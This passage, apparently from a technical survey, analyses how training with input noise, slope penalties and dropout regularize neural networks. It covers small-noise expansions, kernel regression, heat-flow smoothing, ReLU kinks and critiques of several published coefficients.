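Real inputs are rarely spread evenly. Let $p(x)$ be their density, and suppose again that data are unlimited and $f$ can be any smooth function. Expanding both minimizers for small noise gives

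$$\begin{aligned}
\text{noise training:}\quad & f\approx m+\sigma^2\big(\tfrac12\Delta m+\nabla\log p\cdot\nabla m\big),\\[4pt]
\text{slope penalty:}\quad & f\approx m+\sigma^2\big(\Delta m+\nabla\log p\cdot\nabla m\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The vector $\nabla\log p$ points toward regions where inputs are denser. A noisy input is more likely to have come from such a region, so the best output moves toward the targets there. Both methods include this effect with the same strength and differ only in the term $\Delta m$, the curvature of the target.

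If the target $m$ is linear, $\Delta m=0$, so noise training and the slope penalty agree to first order. If the inputs are also Gaussian with variance $s^2$, the two methods agree exactly at every noise level, since both multiply the slope of the target by $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$, the same factor as in ridge regression. They differ for the target $x^2$ with evenly spread inputs, where noise training gives $x^2+\sigma^2$ and the slope penalty gives $x^2+2\sigma^2$.

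Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, study an important case with a linear target. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input. In the denoising version, the network receives $x+\varepsilon$ and must output the clean $x$, so the target is simply $m(x)=x$. Alain and Bengio prove that the best denoising function for small noise is

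$$x+\sigma^2\nabla\log p(x),$$

and prove separately that an autoencoder with a slope penalty has the same first-order solution. The network's output minus its input thus gives an estimate of the direction in which the data become denser.

The agreement depends on the target. Their proof for the slope penalty produces an extra term, $\sigma^2$ times the Laplacian of the solution. To leading order the solution is the target, $x$, whose second derivatives are zero, so the extra term is of order $\sigma^4$ and can be dropped. With a curved target it would remain at order $\sigma^2$.

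For a curved target with evenly spread inputs, halving the coefficient of the slope penalty restores the first-order match with noise training. In the sine example at $\sigma\omega=0.5$, this gives a height of $1/(1+0.125)\approx0.889$, close to the 0.882 from noise training. But for a linear target with unevenly spread inputs, the original coefficient is already correct, and halving it would introduce an error. No single coefficient works for every problem, so a practitioner who replaces noise with a slope penalty has reason to tune the coefficient on held-out data instead of calculating it from $\sigma$.

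The disagreement also disappears when the average target is the same for every distorted version of an input, as with a slightly rotated digit. A flexible network can then match the target and be insensitive to the distortion at the same time, and both methods have that solution. Leen points out that the term linking the prediction error to the change in output vanishes for such a network, because its output does not change under the distortion. This does not apply to the sine wave, whose target changes when the input moves.

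Bishop extends the simplification to cross-entropy, where it has the same weakness. The best output under noise is again the average target over the possible clean inputs, but the simplified penalty generally gives a different first-order correction.

As $\sigma$ goes to zero, the corrections disappear and both methods approach $m$. This assumes that only one function minimizes the clean loss. If many functions do, even a very small penalty determines which one is learned, and two different penalties can lead to very different functions.

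### Finite training sets

With a finite training set, many functions have the same clean loss, because the loss depends only on the outputs at the training points. Only one function still minimizes the loss with input noise, and that function has an exact formula for noise of any size.

Suppose the network receives a noisy input $x$. The training program could have produced it from any training input $x_i$, but nearby ones are more likely. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each, and the best output is the average of the targets weighted by these probabilities:

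$$f(x)=\frac{\sum_i t_i\,e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}} .$$

This formula is Nadaraya–Watson kernel regression, which predicts by averaging nearby examples. Koistinen and Holmstrom, in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, identified it as the function that noise training tends to approximate. The noise level $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighborhood over which the formula averages. Reed and Marks note that noise training thereby defines a target over the entire input space, not just at the training points.

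Take two training points, $x=0$ with target 0 and $x=1$ with target 1. The formula simplifies to an S-shaped logistic curve,

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-1/2)/\sigma^2}} .$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, the outputs at the training points are about 0.12 and 0.88, so the best function under noise does not fit the labels exactly. With $\sigma=0.25$, they are within 0.0004 of the labels, and the curve is nearly flat at both points. The assumption of an exact fit is therefore reasonable when examples with different labels are several $\sigma$ apart. But the curve then rises more sharply between them, with a slope at the midpoint of 4 for $\sigma=0.25$, compared with 1 for $\sigma=0.5$. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, the curve becomes a step halfway between the points, and each input receives the label of its nearest training example.

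The slope penalty, which acts only at the training points, does not select this curve or any other particular one. For any number $c$, the function

$$f(x)=3x^2-2x^3+c\,x^2(1-x)^2$$

passes through both training points and has zero slope at each. Its clean loss and slope penalty are therefore both zero, the lowest possible values. At the midpoint its value is $0.5+c/16$, which for $c=160$ is 10.5, far above either target. The curvature term does not rule out such a function either, because the errors at the training points are zero. Training with actual noise would, since noisy inputs fall between the points and the expected loss grows roughly as $c^2$ when $c$ is large.

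Rifai and colleagues make the same point with a spike, whose slope is zero at the tip but enormous right beside it. They conclude that penalizing the slope at a training point guarantees flatness only for an infinitesimal move away from it. A network with smooth activation functions cannot produce an infinitely sharp spike, but they warn that one with enough capacity could come close to it unless training adds further constraints. This also weakens the conclusion in *Staying on the Manifold* that a small gradient at each training point makes the function flat around that point.

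A real network may be unable to represent the kernel regression formula, or training may stop before reaching it. Koistinen and Holmstrom compared trained networks with kernel regression in simulations. They generated ten noisy vectors per training example in advance, instead of drawing fresh noise at each presentation, and chose the noise level by cross-validation.

In their first experiment, the true function was $0.4\sin x+0.5$, and the observed targets had random errors with standard deviation 0.1. The network had 13 hidden units and 40 adjustable weights. The researchers added noise to the targets as well as the inputs, which does not change the best function because the target noise averages to zero. With 40 training examples, adding noise reduced the network's mean squared distance from the true function over 100 repetitions from 0.0218 to 0.0104. The direct formula, kernel regression,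 reduced it to 0.0045 with the same method of choosing the noise level.

The second experiment reversed that order. The task was to separate two overlapping classes with four input coordinates, and noise was added only to the inputs. With 176 training examples, the error rate was 21.0% for ordinary training, 14.5% for training with noise and 16.4% for kernel regression. The best possible classifier would have had an error rate of 11.6%. The network's limited capacity appears to have helped, perhaps because a small network cannot fit all the local variation in the kernel average.

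In problems like the first experiment, the limited number of examples matters far more than the missing curvature term. The average noise level chosen for 40 examples was about 0.15, and the target has $\omega=1$. With unlimited, evenly spread data, training with that much noise would shrink the wave by about 1.1%, while the slope penalty would shrink it by about 2.2%. The mean squared difference between the two resulting functions would be about 0.00001, roughly a thousandth of the noise-trained network's actual error.

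## What changes when the noise is larger or the network is piecewise linear?

With larger noise, many noisy inputs land where the network behaves differently than it does at the training point, so derivatives at that point no longer determine the average loss. Gaussian noise smooths the loss the way heat spreads through a solid. For squared error, the exact average is the error of the network's smoothed output plus half the variance of its output under the noise. This also holds for piecewise-linear networks, where the small-noise formula misses part of the effect.

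### Averaging as heat flow

Let $u(x,s)$ be the average loss when the noise has variance $s$ on each coordinate. At $s=0$ it is the clean loss, and as $s$ grows it follows the heat equation,

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial s}=\tfrac12\,\Delta u .$$

Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020) state in *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks* that, for bounded functions, averaging over Gaussian noise, convolving with the Gaussian density and solving the heat equation all give the same result.

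The heat equation amounts to applying the small-noise formula over and over. Independent Gaussian noises add up to Gaussian noise whose variance is the sum of theirs, so large noise is equivalent to many small doses. Each dose changes the average by half its variance times a Laplacian, but it is the Laplacian of the loss as smoothed by the earlier doses. The small-noise formula uses the Laplacian of the original loss throughout. As a power series, the solution is

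$$\mathbb{E}\,L(x+\varepsilon)=e^{\sigma^2\Delta/2}L(x)=L+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Delta L+\frac{\sigma^4}{8}\Delta^2L+\dots,$$

where $\Delta^2$ means taking the Laplacian twice.

Each Laplacian multiplies a wave of frequency $\omega$ by $-\omega^2$, so the terms of the series can be large when $\omega$ is large. For the earlier sine wave at $\sigma\omega=2$, where the true height is 0.135, adding the third term moves the estimate from $-1$ to 1, and the sum needs several more terms to settle. The second-order formula is therefore accurate only for very small noise when the function has fine detail. For a smooth network, Grandvalet and colleagues used the heat kernel to bound how far the loss under random noise draws can be from its average.

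Campbell and colleagues train networks in a series of small smoothing steps. They start from a trained network, and each round trains a new network to match the previous one's outputs, with a penalty on the new network's slope. Their experiments use five rounds. With evenly spread inputs, each round is approximately one step of heat flow. However, their basic penalty coefficient is twice what the heat equation requires, for the same reason that the slope penalty in the previous section shrank the sine wave twice as much as noise did. At $\sigma\omega=1$, Gaussian smoothing reduces a wave's height to 0.607. Five rounds with their coefficient reduce it to 0.402, and five rounds with half the coefficient reduce it to 0.621. In practice, they also multiplied the penalty by 5 or 100, depending on the dataset, because the matching term could dominate it early in training.

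### Smoothed error plus variance

The smoothed network is $f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}f(x+\varepsilon)$. As before, the expected squared error is the sum of $\tfrac12(f_\sigma(x)-t)^2$ and half the variance of the output under the noise. This is exact for any $\sigma$ and involves no derivatives, so $f$ does not have to be smooth.

*A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (Dao, Gu and colleagues, 2018) derives the corresponding result for any random change to the input, in models that are linear in a set of features. For a smooth convex loss, the average loss over these changes equals the loss at the average output plus a variance term weighted by half the second derivative of the loss. For squared error, that derivative is constant, so the variance term is exactly proportional to the variance of the output. For two-class cross-entropy, the derivative is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted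 probability at a logit between the average and the noisy one. Since $p(1-p)$ never exceeds ¼, the variance term is at most one eighth of the variance of the logit.

Training thus compares the target with $f_\sigma(x)$, while ordinary use of the network returns $f(x)$, and the two can differ considerably. In the earlier example $f(x)=ax^2$, with target 1 at $x=0$, training with noise gives $a=1/(3\sigma^2)$. The smoothed output at zero is then ⅓, closer to the target than the 0 that $a=0$ would give, but the network still returns 0 for the clean input $x=0$.

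It might seem better to average over noise at prediction time too, but this can make clean predictions worse. In the sine-wave problem at $\sigma\omega=1$, noise training produces a wave of height 0.61 for a target of height 1. Smoothing it again lowers it to 0.37. The average loss, half the squared error, is then:

| Prediction | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Network on noisy inputs | 0.158 |
| Smoothed network | 0.100 |
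| Network on clean inputs | 0.039 |

The variance term makes the wave low. Without it, training would produce a height of 1.65, which smoothing would reduce to exactly 1.

For any convex loss, the smoothed network's loss is no higher than the original network's average loss on noisy inputs, but the table shows that it can be higher than the original network's loss on clean inputs. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) recommends averaging at test time even after training with data augmentation, because with a convex loss the averaged model's expected error is no higher than the original model's. That result concerns symmetries, such as rotations in a task where every orientation of an image is equally likely. Adding Gaussian noise is not such a symmetry, because noisy images are not as common as clean ones. The better-known reason to deploy the smoothed network is to defend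 against adversarial perturbations, which a later section covers.

### The fourth-order term

The next term in the series shows how larger noise starts to penalize curvature itself. For squared error, taking the Laplacian twice gives

$$\Delta^2L=2\lVert H\rVert^2+(\Delta f)^2+4\,\nabla f\cdot\nabla(\Delta f)+(f-t)\,\Delta^2f,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ and $\lVert H\rVert^2$ is the sum of its squared entries. The first two parts are never negative, so the fourth-order term contains a true penalty on squared curvature:

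$$\frac{\sigma^4}{8}\Big(2\lVert H\rVert^2+(\Delta f)^2\Big).$$

The two terms of this penalty come from different parts of the exact split. The $(\Delta f)^2$ term is half the square of the shift in the average output, and the $\lVert H\rVert^2$ term is half the variance that curvature adds. For $f=ax^2$ they equal $\tfrac12a^2\sigma^4$ and $a^2\sigma^4$. Their sum is the $\tfrac32a^2\sigma^4$ that stopped $a$ from growing without limit in the earlier example.

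The remaining parts of $\Delta^2L$ can have either sign, so adding the whole fourth-order term does not guarantee a safe training objective. The term does improve the approximation when the noise is moderate. For the tanh unit with $\sigma=0.1$, the second-order penalty was 0.0066 and the true increase in the loss was 0.0070. The fourth-order term is about 0.0004, which accounts for the difference.

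At that noise level the coefficient of $\lVert H\rVert^2$ is 200 times smaller than that of the squared slope, so squared curvature matters only where the function bends sharply. Rifai and colleagues cited this small size as a reason for their separate slope penalty at noisy inputs. Their coefficient is too small, however. For a squared error without the factor ½, they obtain $\tfrac{\sigma^4}{4}\lVert H\rVert^2$, whereas the correct expression is

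$$\frac{\sigma^4}{2}\lVert H\rVert^2+\frac{\sigma^4}{4}(\Delta f)^2 .$$

They kept only the terms in which all four derivatives are with respect to the same coordinate, although $\varepsilon_i^2\varepsilon_j^2$ also has a nonzero average, $\sigma^4$. They also took the average of $\varepsilon_i^4$ to be $\sigma^4$ instead of $3\sigma^4$, so with a single input coordinate their coefficient is a third of the correct one.

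### Networks with kinks

Many modern networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs $\max(z,0)$. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and is linear in each. Its second derivatives are zero inside every region and undefined at the boundaries, where the function has kinks. A program that computes the curvature term at a training point will therefore almost always get zero.

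The noise can still carry the input across a kink. Consider a network with one input and two hidden units,

$$f(x)=10\max(x-0.05,\,0)+10\max(-x-0.05,\,0).$$

Its graph is flat at zero for inputs between $-0.05$ and $0.05$ and rises steeply on both sides. At $x=0$ with target 0, the clean loss and all its derivatives are zero, so the Taylor series gives no penalty at any order. But with $\sigma=0.1$, the average output is 0.396 and its variance is 0.263, so the expected noisy loss is $\tfrac12(0.396^2+0.263)\approx0.210$. With $\sigma=0.01$, the kinks are five standard deviations away and the loss is less than a billionth. For a ReLU network, then, noise is small only if it is small relative to the distance to the nearest important kink.

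These numbers come from an exact formula. If the input to a ReLU is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the average output is

$$\mu\,G(\mu/s)+s\,g(\mu/s),$$

where $g$ is the standard Gaussian density and $G$ its cumulative distribution function. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) credits Frey and Hinton with first reporting this formula for neural networks, in 1999. Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, extend it to a whole network with one hidden layer. They add a closed formula for the average product of two hidden units' outputs, which supplies the covariances needed for the variance of the network's output. Together with the exact split, this gives the expected squared error at any noise level, kinks included.

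Thompson and McCrory tested their formulas on a network with 12 hidden units that estimates the condition of lithium-ion batteries from two inputs. For 40 test cases, they compared the formulas' results with averages over 1,000 to 1,000,000 random samples. The difference shrank as one over the square root of the number of samples, as expected if sampling error is the only cause.

Deeper networks are harder to analyze because the values that reach the second hidden layer are no longer Gaussian. One option is to treat them as Gaussian anyway. *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (2019) instead handles one ReLU layer exactly and replaces everything after it with a linear approximation around that layer's average output.

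Kinks matter even when the noise is small, as long as the inputs are spread out. For a single unit $\max(x,0)$, noise raises the average output at the kink by about $0.4\sigma$. Halving $\sigma$ therefore halves this shift, whereas a smooth function's shift would fall to a quarter. It also halves the range of inputs close enough to the kink to be affected. Added up over evenly spread inputs, the shift is $\sigma^2/2$ times the change in slope, the same as for a smooth curve whose slope changes by the same amount. A ReLU network can approximate a sine wave with many short straight pieces, and noise then affects it almost as it affects the wave. But the local formula, evaluated inside the pieces, gives only the slope term, because the second derivative there is zero. The resulting error is the same as if the curvature term had been dropped deliberately.

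A practical remedy is to measure the change in slope over a finite step. LeJeune, Balestriero and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Rugosity Regularization via Data Augmentation*, define curvature this way for piecewise-linear networks and call its average over the data "rugosity", or roughness. They trained image classifiers with and without data augmentation (small shifts and horizontal flips). For a residual network on CIFAR-10, augmentation reduced the roughness at the training points from 0.43 to 0.10, while the average size of the Jacobian rose slightly, from 105.0 to 107.3. On a dataset of house numbers, roughness fell from 0.08 to 0.01 and the Jacobian again grew. Finite-step curvature can therefore fall sharply without any reduction in slope. Shifts and flips are much larger and more structured than Gaussian noise, so the experiment does not show that noise training has the same effect.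 The plain convolutional networks also did not show this pattern, since their roughness at the training points was close to zero with or without augmentation.

### Random features

The exact split is easiest to use when the hidden layer is fixed. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (Dhifallah and Lu, 2021) studies such a model, with output $w\cdot a(F^\top x)$. The matrix $F$ is random, the activation function $a$ acts on each hidden unit, and training adjusts only the output weights $w$. Training uses $\ell$ noisy copies of each example.

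As $\ell$ grows, noisy training reaches the same training and test errors as clean training with two modifications. A different activation function replaces $a$, and the loss gains a weighted ridge penalty $\tfrac12w^\top Rw$, where

$$R=c_1F^\top F+c_2I .$$

The numbers $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the activation and the noise level. Dhifallah and Lu specify the new activation only through three averages that it must match, and the noise-averaged version of $a$ matches all three. Their result is therefore the exact split for this model, in which the smoothed hidden units replace the originals and the ridge penalty is the variance term.

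Several of the simulations use the sign function as the activation, which outputs $-1$ or $1$ and has zero slope everywhere except at its jump. The small-noise penalty for such a network is therefore zero at almost every input, even though the actual penalty is not. Averaging the activation over the noise smooths it into an S-shaped curve. With 700 input coordinates, noise of $\sigma=1$ and 180 copies per example, the simulated errors closely matched the predictions.

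The theory requires Gaussian inputs and very large dimensions, and it relies on a conjecture that the hidden units' outputs can be replaced by Gaussian variables with matching averages and correlations. Dhifallah and Lu support the conjecture with simulations but do not prove it. In their classification example, a network trained without noise can fit all the labels once it has about as many hidden units as there are examples, and its test error peaks there. With $\ell$ noisy copies of each example, this point moves to about $\ell$ times as many hidden units, because the network has to fit every copy.

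### Gradients during training

When the first layer is also trained, noise changes the direction of its updates. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* analyzes the gradient of the loss with respect to the first-layer weights in a one-hidden-layer network whose inputs vary much more along one direction than along the others. Two simple components dominate this gradient. The first depends on how the prediction errors correlate with the ordinary variation in the inputs, and the second points along the direction of greatest variation. Sufficiently strong input noise suppresses the second component relative to the rest of the gradient, while the first remains prominent.

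This matters particularly for ReLU networks. If one input direction dominates, an example's position along that direction largely determines which units are active, and the error-driven component can become hard to distinguish from the background. In a simulation with 1,000 input coordinates, adding noise with variance 0.25 made the component distinguishable again. Noise with variance 100 had a similar effect on images of handwritten digits. Noise this large is far outside the range where the small-noise formula applies, and the analysis describes individual gradients, not the function that training finds.

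In the same analysis, a "Jacobian penalty" has the opposite effect and strengthens the component along the dominant direction. This Jacobian contains derivatives with respect to the weights, not the inputs, so the result is consistent with the equivalence between noise and a slope penalty.

### Noise in every layer

A training program can also add noise to the outputs of the hidden layers. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* derives the resulting penalty for a network with noise on the input and on every hidden layer. Count the input as layer 0, let $\sigma_k$ be the noise level in layer $k$, and let $J_k$ be the Jacobian of the final output with respect to the values in that layer. For squared error, the main part of the penalty is

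$$R=\tfrac12\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\sigma_k^2\,\lVert J_k\rVert^2,$$

which is one slope term for each layer that receives noise. For cross-entropy, the matrix $\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ weights each term as before. The curvature terms go into a remainder, together with all higher-order terms and the interactions between noise in different layers.

The researchers interpret $R$ in terms of frequencies. Differentiating a wave multiplies its height by its frequency, so a penalty on the squared slope penalizes each component of the function roughly in proportion to its squared frequency. In an experiment with sums of sine waves, networks trained with noise in their layers learned functions with weaker high frequencies than networks trained without it. When the input noise is large, the slope term overstates the penalty on high frequencies. With evenly spread inputs, the exact variance of a wave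 under noise is proportional to $1-e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2}$, which levels off at 1, while the slope term is proportional to $\sigma^2\omega^2$, which keeps growing. At $\sigma\omega=2$, the first expression is 0.98 and the second is 4.

To measure the remainder, the researchers averaged the noisy loss over 1,000 draws and subtracted the clean loss and $R$. They used six-layer networks with 256 units per layer and noise variances from 0.1 to 4, on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of house prices. $R$ was larger than the remainder for all 250 random initializations and stayed larger through the first 100 training steps. This is a lenient test, since a remainder can be smaller than $R$ and still be substantial. Wide networks are also nearly linear early in training. Even a small term can move the minimum, as it did for the sine wave.

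Comparing training runs directly gives stronger evidence. With noise variance 0.1, networks trained with $R$ had almost the same test loss throughout training as networks trained with actual noise, and both differed clearly from networks trained without either. The derivation assumes smooth functions, but the comparison gave similar results for ReLU networks.

In a ReLU network, training can reduce the effect of hidden noise without changing the function, just by making the hidden values larger. Doubling the weights and constant terms that feed a hidden layer and halving the weights that leave it keeps the function the same but halves $J_k$ for that layer, which divides the layer's penalty by four. Rescaling does not change the input term, which depends only on the function. The researchers found that the active weights in their noise-trained networks became smaller from one layer to the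 next, and they concluded that later layers learn smoother functions. Rescaling could produce the same pattern, so the sizes of the weights are not enough to support that conclusion.

Scaling up the hidden values does not reduce the relative effect of the noise if the noise multiplies each value instead of being added to it. Multiplying a value by a random number with mean 1 is the same as adding noise proportional to the value, so the noise grows by the same factor as the value.

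## Is dropout the same kind of regularizer?

Dropout sets randomly chosen inputs or hidden units to zero during training and scales up the rest. This is equivalent to adding zero-mean noise proportional to each value, so the small-noise formula also applies. In linear regression, dropout is exactly a ridge penalty on rescaled features. In logistic regression, it penalizes rare but informative features less, and it stops resembling ridge regression once the weights are large. In deep networks, the penalty can depend on the labels and can be negative. Part of dropout's benefit in these networks comes from the randomness of individual updates, which no penalty added to the average loss can reproduce.

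### Dropout as multiplicative noise

Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto introduced dropout in 2012, and Hinton credited it with much of the group's large win in that year's ImageNet image recognition contest. With drop probability $\delta$, training replaces each value $x_j$ by

$$\tilde x_j=\begin{cases}0 & \text{with probability }\delta,\\[2pt] x_j/(1-\delta) & \text{with probability }1-\delta.\end{cases}$$

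The scaling keeps the average at $x_j$. The average of $\tilde x_j^2$ is $x_j^2/(1-\delta)$, and subtracting $x_j^2$ leaves a variance of

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,x_j^2 .$$

Each coordinate has its own independent random draw, so the noise covariance $\Sigma$ is diagonal. The general penalty $\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma\,\nabla^2L)$ becomes

$$\frac12\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_j x_j^2\,\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial x_j^2}.$$

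Dropout differs from Gaussian noise only in that each coordinate has its own variance, which is often large. At the common setting $\delta=0.5$, the standard deviation of the noise equals the coordinate's absolute value.

The formula is again exact for a linear model with squared error, and the penalty is $\tfrac12\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_j x_j^2w_j^2$. In the earlier example, with weights $(2,-1)$, input $(3,1)$ and target 4, the four equally likely errors at $\delta=0.5$ are $-4$, 8, $-6$ and 6. Half their mean square is 19, which is the clean loss of 0.5 plus a penalty of 18.5.

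The penalty acts on the contributions $w_jx_j$ and not on the weights themselves. Of all the weight vectors that predict 5 for this input, Gaussian noise favors the shortest, $(1.5, 0.5)$. Dropout favors $(0.83, 2.5)$, which makes both coordinates contribute 2.5. Over a whole dataset, the penalty multiplies $w_j^2$ by the sum of the squared values of feature $j$. It is therefore an ordinary ridge penalty once every feature has the same sum of squares, and a change of units from meters to centimeters makes no difference to it. (Wager and colleagues print the variance with a stray factor of ½, but their penalty is correct.)

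### Rare features in logistic regression

Logistic regression applies the cross-entropy loss to a linear logit $z=w\cdot x$. The loss can be written as $A(z)-tz$, with $A(z)=\log(1+e^z)$. Zero-mean noise leaves the average of $tz$ unchanged, so its whole effect is

$$R=\mathbb{E}\,A(w\cdot\tilde x)-A(w\cdot x).$$

This expression contains no label, and it is never negative because $A$ is convex. Both facts hold for noise of any size. To second order, Wager and colleagues obtain

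$$R\approx\frac12\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_i\sum_j p_i(1-p_i)\,x_{ij}^2\,w_j^2,$$

where $i$ runs over the examples and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of class 1. An example adds to the penalty on $w_j$ only if feature $j$ is nonzero in it and the prediction is uncertain.

Suppose a word's feature is 1 in 4 of 100 documents and 0 in the rest, its weight is 4, and all other weights are zero. In the four documents with the word, $p\approx0.98$, so $p(1-p)$ is about 0.018. In the other 96, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25, but the feature is already zero, so dropout doesn't change it. With $\delta=0.5$ the total penalty is about 0.57. Gaussian noise with the same average variance ($\sigma=0.2$) also perturbs the feature in those 96 documents, so its penalty is about 7.7.

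Wager and colleagues note that a rare feature benefits in this way if it works together with other features to give confident predictions whenever it is active. Being rare is not enough. They simulated this condition with 75 training examples and 1,050 features, of which 50 were informative. These 50 formed five groups of ten, and the features in a group were always active together and with the same sign. Each group was active in 4% of the examples. The other 1,000 features were irrelevant and always active. With both methods tuned, dropout at $\delta=0.9$ correctly classified 73% of the test examples with active informative features, compared with 66% for ridge. Over all test examples, accuracy was 55% for dropout and 53% for ridge, because both labels were equally likely in the other 80% of examples.

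The second-order dropout penalty had a similar advantage on real text, with accuracy 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points higher than with a ridge penalty on six document classification datasets. Since the penalty needs no labels, the researchers also estimated it partly from unlabeled documents. This raised accuracy by another 0.5 to 1.4 points on five of the datasets and lowered it by 0.9 points on the sixth.

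The sum $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)x_{ij}^2$ is also the second derivative of the training loss with respect to $w_j$. Near the best weights, it estimates the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine each weight. So dropout is roughly a ridge penalty that penalizes a weight more when the data determine it well. *Information Geometry of Dropout Training* (Kimura and Hino, 2022) also connects dropout to the Fisher information, using a geometric argument. AdaGrad, an optimizer that takes larger steps for the weights of rarely active features, rescales the weights in a related way.

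### What happens when the weights are large

The second-order formula fails for confident predictions, and a single feature is enough to show it. Let its contribution to the logit be $z$. With $\delta=0.5$, the noisy logit is 0 or $2z$ with equal chance, so the exact penalty is easy to compute:

| Clean logit $z$ | Exact penalty | Second-order formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.097 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.229 | 0.210 |
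| 4 | 0.329 | 0.141 |
| 8 | 0.346 | 0.011 |

As a prediction becomes very confident, the exact penalty levels off, while the formula's penalty falls to zero. When dropout removes the feature, the logit is zero and $A$ is $\ln2$. When dropout keeps the feature, $A$ is nearly equal to the enlarged logit. The average therefore exceeds $A(z)$ by about $\delta\ln2$, or 0.347 here, however large $z$ becomes. Wager and colleagues noticed that their formula underestimates the penalty for confident predictions, but on a newsgroup classification task with 22,000 features, it stayed close to the exact penalty for most of training.

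In *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, Helmbold and Long (2015) prove that if only one weight is nonzero, the exact average penalty per example is at most $\delta\ln2$ times the fraction of examples in which that weight's feature is nonzero. A ridge penalty has no such bound. The bound is lower for rarer features, so the argument for rare features holds without the approximation. For the word in 4 of 100 documents, the exact total is 1.3, compared with the approximate 0.57, but it is still far below the exact 7.2 under Gaussian noise.

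With two features the difference from ridge is plainer. Take the input $(1,1)$ and $\delta=0.5$:

- With weights $(4,0)$ the exact penalty is 0.33.
- With weights $(4,4)$ it falls to 0.17, because either feature can stand in for the other.
- With weights $(4,-4)$ it rises to 1.65, because removing one feature upsets the balance between them.

A ridge penalty would double in both of the last two cases. Raising a weight can therefore lower the dropout penalty. The dropout penalty is also not convex. It stays bounded as either weight grows alone but increases without limit as two opposing weights grow together. The complete training loss is still convex because it averages convex losses over the random draws.

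These differences can determine which classifier training finds. In one of Helmbold and Long's constructions, every example belongs to the same class. One feature points to that class 90% of the time, and a majority vote of the others is always right, but only by a single vote. A weak ridge penalty leads to a perfect classifier. With $\delta=0.5$ and more than 125 features, dropout puts too much weight on the 90% feature and errs at least 10% of the time. In another construction, with two features, dropout with $\delta$ up to 0.5 makes no errors, while ridge penalties over a hundredfold range of strengths misclassify at least one seventh of the examples.

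### Does it matter whether the Taylor series converges?

Schluter (2019), in *On approximating dropout noise injection*, rejects the second-order analysis. Schluter argues that the full Taylor series of the penalty converges only when dropout changes the logit by less than $2\pi$. Training does not guarantee this, so comparisons between dropout and ridge that rely on the series would be ill-founded.

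The figure of $2\pi$ is wrong. A Taylor series converges out to the nearest point in the complex plane where the function breaks down. For $\log(1+e^z)$ those points satisfy $e^z=-1$, and the nearest ones to the real line are $\pm i\pi$. From a clean logit $z$, the distance to them is

$$\sqrt{z^2+\pi^2}.$$

The radius is thus $\pi$ for a completely uncertain prediction and exceeds $2\pi$ once $|z|$ passes 5.4. Schluter's model of the noise is also faulty, because the logit either keeps its clean value or is multiplied by $1/(1-\delta)$, so the noise does not have mean zero. In the example with input $(3,1)$ and weights $(2,-1)$, the model gives a mean squared change of 12.5, while dropout's true variance is 37.

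With the correct radius, the series converges if all the contributions $w_jx_j$ have the same sign and $\delta\le0.5$. The noisy logit then lies between 0 and $2z$, so it differs from $z$ by at most $|z|$, which is always less than the radius. The series can diverge when contributions cancel, as with weights $(4,-4)$, or when $\delta$ exceeds 0.5. At the $\delta=0.9$ of the simulation above, a draw that keeps every feature moves the logit by nine times its clean value.

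But the second-order term can be inaccurate even when the full series converges. In the table, the series converges at $z=8$, yet the second-order value is about 30 times too small. The term can also be accurate when the series diverges. Suppose 200 features each contribute $+0.025$ to the logit and another 200 each contribute $-0.025$, with $\delta=0.5$. The clean logit is 0 and the radius of convergence is $\pi$. If dropout removes all the negative contributions and none of the positive ones, the logit changes by 10, so the full series diverges. But such a draw is extremely unlikely, and the typical change is only about 0.5. The second-order formula gives 0.0313, close to the true penalty of about 0.0303.

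The approximation's accuracy depends on whether the likely changes in the logit are small enough for a quadratic to fit the loss well. The same is true of Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size. Its full series for this loss diverges at every $\sigma$ above zero, but the small-noise formula still becomes accurate as $\sigma$ shrinks. Schluter's conclusion is therefore too strong, although the warning about large weights is sound and agrees with the exact results of Helmbold and Long.

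### Dropout in hidden layers

Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, apply the expansion to a hidden layer. Let $h_k$ be the value of hidden unit $k$, and let $J$ be the Jacobian of the logits with respect to these values. For cross-entropy, the slope term is

$$\frac12\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_k h_k^2\,\big[J^\top(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top)J\big]_{kk}.$$

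If several layers use dropout, their terms add up to second order. The researchers leave out the curvature term because it can be negative. (They also print the factor as $q/(q-1)$, with $q$ for the drop probability; the denominator should be $1-q$.)

Because of the factor $h_k^2$, rescaling the layers does not weaken this penalty the way it weakens the one from additive noise. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (Helmbold and Long, 2017) proves this for ReLU networks without approximation. If the scaling factors of the layers multiply to 1, and the constant terms scale to match, the output stays the same for every random choice of dropped units. The same rescaling does change the weight decay penalty.

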